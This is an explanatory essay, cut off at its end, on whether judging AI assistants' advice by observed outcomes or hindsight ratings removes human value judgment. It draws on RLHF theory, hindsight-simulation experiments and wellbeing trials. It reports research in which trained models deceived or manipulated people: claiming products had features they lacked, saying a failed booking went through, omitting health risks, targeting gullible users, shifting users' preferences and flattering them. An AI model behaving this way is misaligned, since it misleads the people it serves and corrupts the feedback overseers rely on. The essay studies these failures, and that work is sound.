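# Whether Observed Consequences Remove or Merely Postpone Human Value Judgment

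## Judging an AI's value choices by their results

Companies train AI assistants partly on human opinion. People compare an assistant's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more frequent. But whether some answers are good, such as advice about a job, a house or a medical treatment, depends on what happens later, and a person who reads the advice on the day can only guess how it will turn out. One proposal is to use an *outcome standard*, a rule that judges a choice by its observed results instead of by someone's opinion of it at the time. Under such a rule, the advice was good if the people who took it are better off.

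Whether judging an AI's value choices by their results removes human value judgment depends on the words "better off". An observer can record income, blood pressure or hours spent with friends, but "better off" is a *valuation*, a judgment that one state of affairs is better or worse than another, and someone has to make it. An outcome standard might remove the need for a person to make that judgment, or it might only change when they make it. Economists, doctors and philosophers of science were arguing about versions of this problem long before chatbots existed.

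### What raters teach a model

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any answer. They then train the assistant further to produce answers that score highly.

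Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise the assumption underneath, which is that a single reward function can represent what people prefer. The most common model of the rater makes the probability of a choice proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. For two answers, A worth *a* and B worth *b*, that gives

P(rater picks A) = e^(βa) / (e^(βa) + e^(βb))

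where β stands for how reliably the rater picks the better answer. At β = 0 the rater tosses a coin; at very high β the rater almost never errs. With β = 1 and A one point better than B, the rater picks A about 73 per cent of the time. Developers run the formula backwards: they see A win 73 per cent of comparisons and infer that A is a point better.

Used this way, the formula treats mistakes as noise that more ratings will average out, but many mistakes lean in one direction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention framing effects, anchoring and the misjudging of high and low probabilities. If 73 per cent of raters pick the worse answer because it sounds more confident, the reward model will score it one point higher, and another million ratings with the same bias won't correct the score. This is the *rater problem*: training on human ratings teaches what raters approve of, which can differ from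 what is good when raters are mistaken, misled or not knowledgeable enough to judge. Developers can't easily estimate the bias and subtract it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, citing Armstrong and Mindermann, note that observed choices fit several incompatible accounts of what people want, including the absurd one that people consistently act against their own preferences.

### A job in another city

In an invented case, Ruth asks an assistant whether to accept a better-paid job four hours from home. The assistant recommends accepting it, and she moves. A year later her income is 30 per cent higher, and she sees her old friends twice a month instead of eight times. On a scale from 0 to 10, she rated her satisfaction with her life as a whole at 7 before the move and rates it at 8 now.

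A rater grading the advice on the day it was given would have had to predict how Ruth's year would go and also judge whether such a year was worth having. Under the outcome standard, observation replaces the prediction. This helps because nobody has to guess whether the employer would keep its promises or how often Ruth would drive home at weekends, and a persuasive paragraph about the new city can't change what she was paid. But someone still has to judge what the year was worth.

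"Her income rose by 30 per cent" and "she sees her friends less" are descriptions. So is "she answered 8", although it describes Ruth's own valuation, which anyone can record without sharing. "She is more satisfied than she was" is a slightly stronger claim, because Ruth may now use the scale differently. "The move made her more satisfied" is a causal claim, which is still factual but hard to check because it depends on what would have happened had she stayed.

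"Ruth is better off" follows from the 8 only if we add a premise, such as that people are better off when they are more satisfied with their lives. If we instead assume that close friendship counts for more than pay or contentment, the same records imply that she is worse off. Further measurement of Ruth's year will not show which premise is right. "The advice was good" requires further premises, such as whether her friends' loss counts and whether an adviser deserves credit for luck.

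Philosophers have long worked on the missing premise. Plant (2025), in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, starts from the three standard theories of wellbeing, a list that goes back to Derek Parfit, and considers a fourth alongside them that has become popular with social scientists and governments.

| Theory | What wellbeing consists in | What would settle Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
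| Hedonism | A positive balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience | How she felt, day by day, over the year |
| Desire satisfaction | Getting what one wants | What she wanted, and whether she got it |
| Objective list | Several goods, such as knowledge, love and friendship, whatever one thinks of them | How much of each good she gained or lost |
| Life satisfaction | A favourable judgment of one's life overall | The change from 7 to 8 |

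The facts given allow an immediate verdict only under the life satisfaction theory. A hedonist would want a record of her moods. Plant argues that the life satisfaction theory is a kind of desire theory, and he rejects it, partly because it lets people's wellbeing rise or fall for any reason they like.

People who hold different theories can still use the same survey question. Plant observes that some researchers favour life satisfaction scores because they are hedonists and think the scores track happiness, while others think a person's evaluation of her own life matters in itself. Both would record Ruth's 8, but they disagree about what would make it wrong. Suppose she feels low on most days and answers 8 because she is proud of the job. The hedonist would consider the score inaccurate and want a better instrument, while the other researcher would accept it because Ruth does judge that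 her life is going well.

### Where valuation enters

Value judgment enters most obviously in the choice of what to measure. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, uses an article by Kahneman and Deaton which found, according to its title, that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional wellbeing. Whether economic growth promotes wellbeing therefore depends on which of the two a researcher calls wellbeing. Ruth gained mainly money, so the two measures are likely to give different results in her case.

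Somebody also has to design the instrument. In *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) explain that psychologists check their questionnaires mainly by seeing whether the scores correlate with the things one would expect. One well-known five-item scale of life satisfaction passed in part because the scores of 53 elderly people in Illinois correlated at 0.43 with interview ratings of how active they were and how far they directed their own learning. This supports the scale only if one already thinks active, self-directed people tend to be satisfied with their lives.

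Alexandrova and Haybron then imagine two questionnaires that could both pass as valid, though one tracks money more closely and the other relationships. Real measures have differed in a similar way. People's evaluations of their lives correlated more strongly with material prosperity, while measures of feeling correlated more strongly with factors such as respectful treatment and having friends to count on. Alexandrova and Haybron conclude that statistical tests alone cannot show which questionnaire is better. Ruth's score could therefore rise on one validated questionnaire and fall on another.

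Developers might record every result instead of choosing among them, but RLHF-style training needs a single number, so they would still have to weight the results. Suppose Ruth's extra income scores +3 and her lost evenings with friends score −4, with a weight of *w* on income and 1 − *w* on friendship. The total is 3*w* − 4(1 − *w*), or 7*w* − 4, which is above zero when *w* is more than 4/7, about 0.57. An assistant trained with a weight of 0.6 would learn to recommend moves like Ruth's, while one trained with a weight of 0.5 would learn to advise against them. The scores of +3 and −4 are also value judgments, because someone has to choose a common unit for pounds and evenings.

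Whether a result is good also depends on what it is compared with. Ruth earns 30 per cent more than she did last year, but perhaps less than a rival offer would have paid her, and she may still be poorer than her new neighbours. Economists also have to decide whether to compare people with those around them when they define poverty. Menon and Stegenga (2023) point out in *Sisyphean science* that economists can count the people who cannot afford a certain bundle of goods or those who fall below a certain point in the income distribution, and that values influence which they think more significant. The judgment also depends on when the result is measured. Alexandrova takes an example from Elizabeth Anderson's work on divorce research. A researcher who sees divorce purely as a loss will look for shock and loneliness straight afterwards, while one who sees it as a transformation has reason to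 follow how people cope for years. Similarly, Ruth's situation in her second month, when she knows nobody, is as much a result of the advice as her situation in her twelfth.

Judging advice by its results also requires deciding whose verdict counts. Before the move, Ruth might have said that friends come first, and a year in the new city might have changed her mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list this among the limits of preference-based training: it is unclear what alignment with a person means once the person's preferences change. Advice makes the problem worse because it helped cause the change. An assistant that talked people into lives they later approved of would score well, whatever their earlier selves would have thought. Supporters of life satisfaction surveys reply, in aPassage Plant quotes from Frijters and colleagues, that the surveys put individuals "at the top of judgement tree".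 Many people will find that attractive, but it is a view about who ought to judge, and no survey could have produced it.

### Mixed claims

Alexandrova calls statements such as "moving for work improves wellbeing" *mixed claims*. These are empirical hypotheses about a causal or statistical relation in which at least one variable is defined in a way that presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment. (A prudential judgment is about what is good for the person concerned.) One of her examples is the finding that long commutes go with lower wellbeing. Evidence can overturn this finding, for example by showing that commuters were gloomy people to begin with. Such evidence tests the link between commuting and whatever the researchers measured, but not their decision to call that measure wellbeing.

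In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova describes how some scientists would rather not decide what true wellbeing is. They see their job as studying how people's experiences relate to personality or income, and leave the definition to others. The classic way to avoid the decision, which she takes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, is to make the claim conditional. A scientist can say "If wellbeing is life satisfaction, Ruth's move improved it" without accepting that wellbeing is life satisfaction.

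Alexandrova thinks this only pushes the judgment to another stage, since researchers must still choose which "if" to investigate. They cannot simply adopt their community's idea of wellbeing, because members of the community disagree. They cannot study every idea, because the list is very long and includes wellbeing as knowledge of God. In her view, handing the question to philosophers or elected officials does not work either, because value decisions arise throughout the research and scientists learn about value from the facts they study. Developmental psychologists, for example, came to regard attachment as crucial to children's wellbeing because they knew what institutions did to orphans.

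Peters (2020) replies to each point in *Values in science*. Researchers could use the notion of wellbeing that most people in a community hold, or report how many people accept it. They could settle definitions before the science starts, so that the science itself stays free of values. Philosophers and officials who did their job properly would listen to what the psychologists know about orphans. Stating the assumption as an explicit "if" also lets readers see it and reject it.

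Peters seems right that the values in a measure need not be the scientist's own. But someone who chooses to "use the majority's notion" is still deciding whose values count. The conditional may be enough for a journal article, but it is not enough for an AI developer, because a reward cannot leave the "if" open. Someone has to assert that the assistant should promote life satisfaction, or something else, and that assertion makes the claim mixed again.

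How serious a problem this is depends on how many people would dispute the premise. Menon and Stegenga look for "bifurcation points", places in an argument where replacing one set of values with another leads to an incompatible conclusion from the same evidence. They count only disagreements that real people have, because a value system nobody holds is no reason to distrust a result. Alexandrova makes a similar point. She hopes that good measures of child wellbeing pick out conditions that help children grow up happier, healthier and better connected to others, and these conditions count as good on every major theory. Claims that hold under all these theories get "objectivity on the cheap". If Ruth's employer had gone bankrupt in the first month and left her broke, friendless and miserable, hardly anyone would need to settle whether hedonism is true before judging the outcome bad.

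This reply is strong where it applies. Its weakness is that people are poor at noticing which of their premises are open to dispute. IAI's *The blurred line between facts and values* argues that value judgments can be so embedded in everyday life that they go unnoticed. Developers who all moved for work in their twenties may not see that "more money and a better job" is a premise.

### Four things that could happen to the judgment

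An outcome standard could *remove* human judgment altogether, and for part of Ruth's case it does. If the assistant told her she would earn more, she can check whether it was right by looking at her payslip, and no one needs to approve. This works for checking a forecast, but not for deciding whether the thing forecast was worth having.

Judging advice by its results could *postpone* the value judgment until after the result. At the end of Ruth's year, she or someone who has read about it grades the advice. This is a *hindsight rating*, a rating from someone who has seen what the choice led to. Such a rater knows far more than one who graded the advice on the day, but must still judge what matters and can be wrong about it. Menon and Stegenga discuss a similar move in science, where researchers report probabilities and leave policymakers to accept or reject the hypothesis, which means the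 policymakers must make the value judgment.

Developers could also make the judgment once, in advance, and build it into the measure. In one version of scientific impartiality that Alexandrova describes, researchers first settle every value question about measures and methods, and values then play no further part in whether they accept the hypothesis. This protects against bending the rules after the results are in, but the measure then limits what anyone can find. In her examples, researchers using a life satisfaction questionnaire cannot discover a constant complainer whose life is going well, and those measuring pleasant feeling cannot discover a tortured artist whose life is going well. If developers choose life satisfaction, none of Ruth's answers can show them that they should have asked about something else.

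The remaining possibility is that the standard narrows the judgment to fewer and easier questions. People have to value only a few known facts instead of a whole imagined future, and those who would have disagreed about the forecast may agree about the facts. This should help most when results are hard to foresee but easy to value, as with the bankrupt employer, and least when everyone could foresee the results but disagreed about whether they wanted them.

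These possibilities can also occur together. Scoring the assistant by Ruth's 8 combines two of them, because the developers decide in advance that her verdict is the one that counts, and Ruth gives it a year later.

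## Hindsight ratings in the training of language models

Ruth needs a year to find out how her move went, and a developer collecting thousands of training examples can't wait that long for each. Letting people make bad decisions so that a model can learn from their regret would also be hard to defend. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by simulating the outcome. Its method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows raters what would plausibly follow from the advice before asking for a rating. *RLHS* tests the method mainly on shopping assistants, where one round works as follows.

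1. A customer, usually a language model playing the part, asks the assistant about three products.
2. The customer buys one of them or leaves.
3. A *world model*, here another language model that predicts what happens next, supplies the result, for instance that the television lacks the resolution the customer wanted.
4. The customer rates the service, knowing both the conversation and the result.

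Ordinary RLHF leaves out the third step, so the customer rates the conversation before the television arrives and has to predict whether it will do what the assistant claimed. Most of what the customer knows about the television came from the assistant, so training rewards claims that raise expectations. This makes the rater problem worse, because the model learns which exaggerations earn high ratings.

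### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues express the difference as two quantities. Let *s* be the state of the world (here, what each television can really do), *z* the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and *θ* the customer's preferences. EU(*s*, *z*; *θ*) is the utility a customer in state of mind *z* can expect in world *s*, given what such a customer will go on to do. Then

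foresight value = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from P(s | w)

where b(s | z) is what the customer believes about the world after talking to the assistant, and P(s | w) is what the world model predicts from its own information *w*. In words, the foresight value is how well the customer expects things to turn out. The hindsight value is how well the world model expects them to turn out for a customer who acts on those beliefs. The conversation can change b, but it can't change P as long as developers keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

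One of the paper's examples involves three televisions. A costs $1,807 and B costs $1,475, and both have 8K resolution. C costs $953 and has 4K resolution, which is less sharp. Suppose that an 8K set is worth $2,000 to the customer and a 4K set is worth $500 (these valuations are invented). Suppose also that the customer is 90 per cent sure of whatever the assistant says about resolution, and that the world model's specifications are correct.

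| | Assistant truthfully recommends B | Assistant falsely claims C has 8K |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight value | $1,850 − $1,475 = $375 | $1,850 − $953 = $897 |
| Hindsight value | $2,000 − $1,475 = $525 | $500 − $953 = −$453 |

The $1,850 is 0.9 × 2,000 + 0.1 × 500. The lie scores $522 more than the truth if the customer rates her expectations, but $978 less if she rates the simulated result. In the second case, the lie still gets her to buy C, but her false belief about C no longer raises the assistant's score, and the bad purchase lowers it.

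The world model doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. The assistant can learn something false about televisions from the model's mistakes, but those mistakes don't depend on what the assistant tells the customer, so it can't get a higher rating by sounding more certain.

Liang and colleagues also prove that ratings come closer to the customer's long-run utility as the rater sees more of the future. They discount each later step by a factor γ. Ignoring everything after *N* steps then changes the measured difference between two courses of action by at most γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ), where R is the gap between the best and worst reward possible in one step. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, that limit is 9 when the rater sees no future steps, about 1.1 after twenty steps and about 0.05 after fifty. The proof assumes that the rater judges by the customer's preferences *θ*, with only random noise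 in the choices. The bound therefore covers only the error from ignoring later steps, and seeing more steps would not correct a rater's wrong values.

### Simulated customers

The experiments covered three kinds of advice, on marketplace products, restaurants and online courses. Each task had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian food. The customer chose one of three options or none. Every option had a price and eight features, any of which the listing could omit. Only the assistant could see the full listings. Liang and colleagues trained two small open models from Meta, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, with 10,000 training comparisons per task. A larger Meta model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the customer, the rater and the world model.

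In most runs the rater had *partial hindsight*, or limited information about the outcome, such as whether the item bought met the customer's requirement. In others the rater had *oracle hindsight*, or full information about the outcome. Partial hindsight is closer to what a real buyer knows.

When Llama-2-7b was trained on immediate ratings, customer satisfaction was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but "true utility", a score the researchers calculated from the purchases, was −0.71. Training with partial hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised true utility to 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the assistant's own small model ran the simulation, which supports the claim that a mediocre world model is good enough.

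The published dialogues show where the difference comes from. One customer choosing among the three televisions above wanted one that could play 3D films. The model trained on immediate ratings answered that all three could, although C's listing did not specify this, and the customer bought C. The model trained with hindsight answered that A and B could but that this was not specified for C, and the customer bought B.

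Training on immediate ratings also did some damage outside shopping. HaluEval tests whether a model can spot made-up answers. On its question-answering part, Llama-3-8b scored 0.57 before any of this training, 0.50 after training on immediate ratings and 0.58 after training with hindsight, so on this test hindsight mainly avoided harm. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested the models trained on immediate ratings further and found more evidence that this kind of training makes a model's output indifferent to truth, but this doesn't test whether hindsight fixes the problem.

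In all of these runs, a language model graded purchases made by a language model. To check whether the model was a good substitute for people, Liang and colleagues asked people to compare two stores' chatbots in ten scenarios, with 30 people per scenario. The majority agreed with the model's choice of store in all ten, and the model's purchases matched people's 95 per cent of the time. Agreement in all ten scenarios is encouraging, but the test is small. If the true rate of agreement were 74 per cent, this result would still occur about one time in twenty.

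### Two hundred shoppers

The researchers then recruited 200 human participants in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research volunteers, and divided them among ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a Llama-3-8b assistant trained on immediate ratings, and ten used one trained with partial hindsight.

Each participant saw a list of items with hidden features and received a requirement, such as "must have 8K resolution". She could ask the assistant about the feature or the price, or decide whether to buy. The researchers had generated the assistant's replies beforehand. After buying or leaving, she rated her satisfaction from 1 to 5. Only buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it. Liang and colleagues count a return as regret.

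| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (share returning the item) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two assistants' immediate ratings were indistinguishable. After buyers learned what they had bought, the RLHF assistant's rating fell by more than a point, while the hindsight-trained assistant's barely changed. Leaving without buying scores 0 on true utility, and the RLHF assistant's customers did worse than that on average. Immediate satisfaction had no significant correlation with true utility for the RLHF assistant, but the two were correlated for the hindsight-trained assistant. This suggests that people can rate a conversation reasonably well immediately afterward when the assistant isn't misleading them.

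The keep-or-return choice records conduct instead of a number. A purchase is evidence of *revealed preference*, what a person's choice shows they wanted when they chose. Keeping the item is evidence of *revealed satisfaction*, what a person's conduct after living with a result suggests about how content they are with it. Return visits to a shop or a clinic can serve as similar evidence. But participants in this study did not live with a result. They earned $1.10 for about five minutes' work, received no television, and were only told whether the item had a feature they had been instructed to look for. It would be surprising if they had not rated the assistant lower when the item lacked the feature. The study is good evidence that hindsight training produces an assistant that misleads people less, but much weaker evidence of how people judge results they have to live with.

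### What counts as a good purchase

True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the customer buys an item that fails the requirement. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price the customer paid. The same three televisions can be scored for two requirements, 8K resolution and HDR. Only C has HDR, which widens the range between the brightest and darkest parts of the picture.

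| Purchase | Price | Score if the requirement is 8K | Score if the requirement is HDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,807 | 1,475 / 1,807 = 0.82 | −1 |
| B | $1,475 | 1,475 / 1,475 = 1 | −1 |
| C | $953 | −1 | 953 / 953 = 1 |
| Nothing | $0 | 0 | 0 |

The televisions, the prices and the customer's money are the same in the last two columns. The best purchase becomes one of the worst because somebody wrote a different requirement on the card.

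Suppose a participant whose card specifies 8K buys C. She learns that it is a 4K set, finds that she can't see the difference from her sofa, and is delighted to have saved $522. She rates the assistant 5 and keeps the television. Her regret is zero and her true utility is −1. The formula doesn't allow for her discovering that she doesn't need 8K, although one of the main things people learn from living with a purchase is what they need.

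The formula contains other judgments too. An unsuitable set scores −1 whether it cost $953 or $1,807. Paying double for a suitable set still scores 0.5, so the researchers treat heavy overpaying as better than buying nothing. The experiments varied whether the simulated customers cared about a low price, but the formula as Liang and colleagues state it counts price for every customer. These choices are reasonable for a shopping experiment, but another team could reasonably have made different ones.

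The training itself includes the same advance judgment. The prompt for the simulated rater contains the customer's "absolute requirement" for a named feature, followed by the question of which store gave the more satisfactory service. So the researchers decided what would count as good before any conversation took place, and the rater applied their decision once the result was known. Hindsight corrected only the false forecast that C would have 8K or play 3D films.

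Partial hindsight doesn't correct every forecast either, because a buyer learns only about the item she bought. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but couldn't see the prices. Options A and B both had adjustable racks, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight presented A as the only suitable option, and the customer bought it. The purchase scores 770 / 950, or 0.81, but the dishwasher has the racks she wanted, and she has no way of knowing that she could have spent $180 less. Similarly, a shopper who leaves because the assistant wrongly told her that nothing suitable was in stock has no way of discovering the error. Oracle hindsight would expose both errors, but it is available only in simulations.

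### Results that really happened

Other researchers have trained models on real events instead of simulated ones, mostly in forecasting. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) at Lightning Rod Labs trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about events in the news. For each question, the model could read only articles from before a certain date and had to estimate the probability *p* that the event would happen. The reward was log(*p*) if the event then happened and log(1 − *p*) if it didn't. A forecast of 0.8 receives a reward of −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't.

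Training reduced the average squared error of the model's probabilities from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, a better result than that of a model seven times as large without this training. Turtel and colleagues used events that were already over. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live version, which stores each prediction, waits for the event and then assigns the reward.

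In this forecasting training, no person rates the model's answers, and persuasive wording cannot change the score. A second language model with access to later news still has to judge whether each event took place. Neither a person nor a model judges whether the event was good or bad, so correctly forecasting a famine earns the same reward as correctly forecasting a peace treaty.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes training models on what users write next in a conversation. If a user complains that she asked for only a yes or no, developers can show the model the conversation again with the complaint included. Words in the original reply that become less likely were probably part of the mistake, and training makes them rarer. The user supplies the judgment, but only with the hindsight she has by her next message. By then she can notice an ignored instruction,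 but it is far too early to recognize bad career advice by its results.

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, build on the hindsight idea with an assistant that remembers a user's tastes and corrects its memory after she has seen what it did. In their example, Kate likes Coke on the first day, wants tea on the second because she is sleepy, and has switched to coffee by the third. Each time the assistant acts on its outdated memory, Kate corrects it. The team proves that one correction per change of taste is enough when the assistant has no other reason for doubt. If Kate's tastes change five times in 1,000 rounds, an assistant that updates after the first error following each change makes at most five mistakes, while one that never hears from her after acting keeps making mistakes in a constant share of the rounds.

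Unlike the shopping experiments, this model lets the person's preferences change, but the assistant plays no part in changing them. Whatever Kate wants today is correct by definition. An assistant that had got her hooked on coffee would therefore look the same as one that served a taste for coffee she already had.

### When the assistant changes the judge

The equations for foresight and hindsight value treat the customer's preferences, *θ*, as fixed. Her beliefs and mood can change during the conversation, but her preferences are the same when she rates the result as when the conversation began. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The standard description of a learning agent, a Markov decision process, has states, actions and one reward function. In their version, the reward function depends on the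 person's state of mind, which the agent's actions can change.

They give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health achieves this better than nagging, so the assistant soothes her, and she ends up eating badly but sincerely content. Alice would afterwards rate the advice as excellent, though she might have been horrified if she had foreseen this outcome when she made her original request.

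In a second example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories that would make him a believer. Bob now values each such act at −100, but as a believer he would value it at +100. If the assistant does it three times, the total is −300 by his current preferences and +300 by the preferences he would have as a believer.

| Preferences used | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
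| Bob's at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Bob's at the end | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

A hindsight rating uses Bob's preferences at the end. Carroll and colleagues call this objective "final reward" and grant that people's wants and judgments generally become more refined with time, which is a good reason to use it. But they object that this reasoning doesn't account for the agent's influence on Bob's preferences. An agent trained on his final verdict gains from converting him even if it plans only one step ahead, whereas an agent trained on his verdict at each moment has to plan at least three steps ahead to gain from it. They describe final reward as "carte blanche for influence incentives". They also classify ordinary RLHF as similar to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it. Hindsight ratings therefore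 didn't create the problem, though a longer wait gives it more time to develop.

The two bodies of theory differ on the effects of a longer horizon. Liang and colleagues prove that it always tightens the limit on the rater's error. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases with two possible sets of preferences, that a long enough horizon makes influence worthwhile whenever the changed person would on average give clearly higher moment-by-moment scores than the unchanged person ever could. They add that a longer horizon sometimes helps, as when the harm from clickbait shows up later in users' loss of trust. Which result matters more depends on the advice. A chat about televisions is unlikely to change what somebody wants from life, so holding *θ* fixed is a fair simplification. It is a poor one for advice about diets, therapy or moving to another city, which is often partly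 meant to change the person.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that show when a later rating would help. Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the feedback of simulated users. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, the booking tool failed, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. A rating given at the airport would correct this, because by then the user would know there was no booking. In another setting, the user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who went ahead had a pleasant experience and then rated the assistant higher, and the model learned to leave out the dangers. These ratings rewarded harmful advice even though they came after the result, because the pleasure came before the rating and the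 illness would come long after it. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. But in a separate set of therapy conversations, they found that a model can learn to single out gullible users even when these are only 2 per cent of the total, so the pattern could do damage even if it were rare.

Waiting longer would reveal the illness but not a change like Alice's, because she is as pleased at the end of the year as she was after a month. The project page for *RLHS* warns that an AI can raise its reward by manipulating a rater's beliefs or emotions. Hindsight simulation protects strongly against false beliefs about the product, but less so against emotional manipulation, since the rater has still read the whole conversation and may have liked the salesman.

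One defence is to settle what the person wants beforehand and hold the assistant to it. The shopping experiments in effect do this, because the prompt restates the requirement at the moment of rating and sales talk cannot alter it. Carroll and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a therapy chatbot that serves the preferences Charlie had when he arrived. If Charlie arrived approving of his own unhealthy habits of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them by himself. Holding to the original wish does not reliably prevent influence either. In a case they adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant faithful to that ambition would push him into a life that he then hates.

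They compare eight objectives, and each either rewards influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the assistant often does nothing. The most cautious, which they devised themselves, permits a course of action only if every version of the person that could result rates it at least as highly as having no assistant. Under this objective, the assistant could advise Ruth to move only if both the Ruth who puts her friends first and the Ruth who has come to love the new city approved. If they disagreed, the assistant would say nothing.

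Later work addresses which changes of preference should count. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, and suggests that a later view deserves more weight when it reflects a well-formed preference. Applying this test requires knowing why the person changed her mind, which a rating doesn't record. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes that developers measure how far a person's preferences have moved from a baseline, and cap the movement both in any one step and in total over a period. A cap is easier to enforce than a theory of legitimacy, but someone has to set it and choose the baseline, and the right baseline varies with culture and age. A cap would also restrict an assistant that talks a smoker into quitting as much as one that talks a non-smoker into starting, if the two shifts are equally large. *Constructive Alignment* is most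 concerned about shifts that leave the person worse off, but someone would have to judge which shifts do so before treating the two assistants differently.

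## Trials that measured wellbeing after talking to an AI

The shoppers in the hindsight experiment never owned the televisions they asked about. To judge an assistant by how its advice affects people's lives, researchers need participants who bring their own problems and report later how they are doing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran such a trial in July 2025. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports that most people said they had followed the AI's advice, but they ended up no better off on the trial's own wellbeing score than people who had chatted to it about their hobbies.

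### A twenty-minute conversation

The researchers recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population. Each person answered questionnaires about mood, health and daily life, and chose a subject: health, careers or relationships. The researchers then randomly assigned them to nine groups. Eight groups talked for 20 minutes about a problem of their own with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. These groups differed only in whether the model's instructions stressed safety, called for concrete steps, and included the person's questionnaire answers. The ninth group, the controls, talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest. Everyone repeated the questionnaires straight after the conversation, and about 95 per cent did so again two to three weeks later.

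The preparations for the trial show that even experts find it hard to rate advice when it is given. To build a filter for harmful replies, the team recruited clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors to grade sample advice from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 depending on the subject, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team excluded the least consistent graders, dropped the answers that graders disagreed about most, and trained the filter on the rest. During the trial, the filter replaced suspect replies before participants read them. Without it, 22 people would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply, so the results apply to GPT-4o with its worst advice removed.

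### One trial, several verdicts

| Measure | Talked about a problem | Talked about a hobby |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| How much higher followers rated the advice than non-followers did (five-point scale) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Wellbeing just after the talk, relative to controls | −0.09 | 0 |
| Wellbeing two to three weeks later, relative to controls | −0.02 | 0 |
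| How much more followers' wellbeing had improved than non-followers', two to three weeks later | 0.11 | 0.17 |

If success means that people act on the advice, GPT-4o did very well. People said they had followed advice on high-stakes matters, such as a career move, about as often as small suggestions. But people can follow bad advice too. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people followed advice more often when the model had flattered them. A developer who rewarded an assistant whenever people followed its advice might therefore train it to flatter.

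These figures also rely on people's own reports of what they did. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) instead recorded a decision about real money, namely how participants would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. They rated the AI far higher than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations for both trustworthiness and quality of advice. The average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The AI endorsed people's plans in 87 per cent of conversations, against 47 per cent for human advisers, which may help to explain both the high ratings and the lack of effect. The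 data do not show whether £25.80 or £30.40 is the better gift, because that depends on how much weight one gives to malaria prevention against the donor's own needs.

In the Institute's trial, participants judged the advice in hindsight, after living with the result, by answering the follow-up survey question "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" Those who had followed the advice answered about a point higher than those who hadn't. The gap was just as large in the control group, which had received suggestions about hobbies, so it doesn't by itself show that the advice was valuable.

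Luettgau and colleagues raise the possibility that following almost any reasonable suggestion does people good. They also consider that people who follow suggestions might have felt better anyway, or might tend to give researchers favourable reports. Their figures give some support to the idea that followers were different from the start. People who later reported following the advice had already gained more than the others by the end of the conversation, by 0.05 points on the wellbeing score in the advice groups and 0.13 among the controls. Nobody had yet had time to act on the advice, so following it can't explain this early lead.

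Hindsight can't settle this because the followers don't know what would have happened otherwise. Ruth can't be sure her move made her more satisfied for the same reason. A randomly assigned control group lets researchers estimate what would have happened on average, though not for any one person.

### Compared with what?

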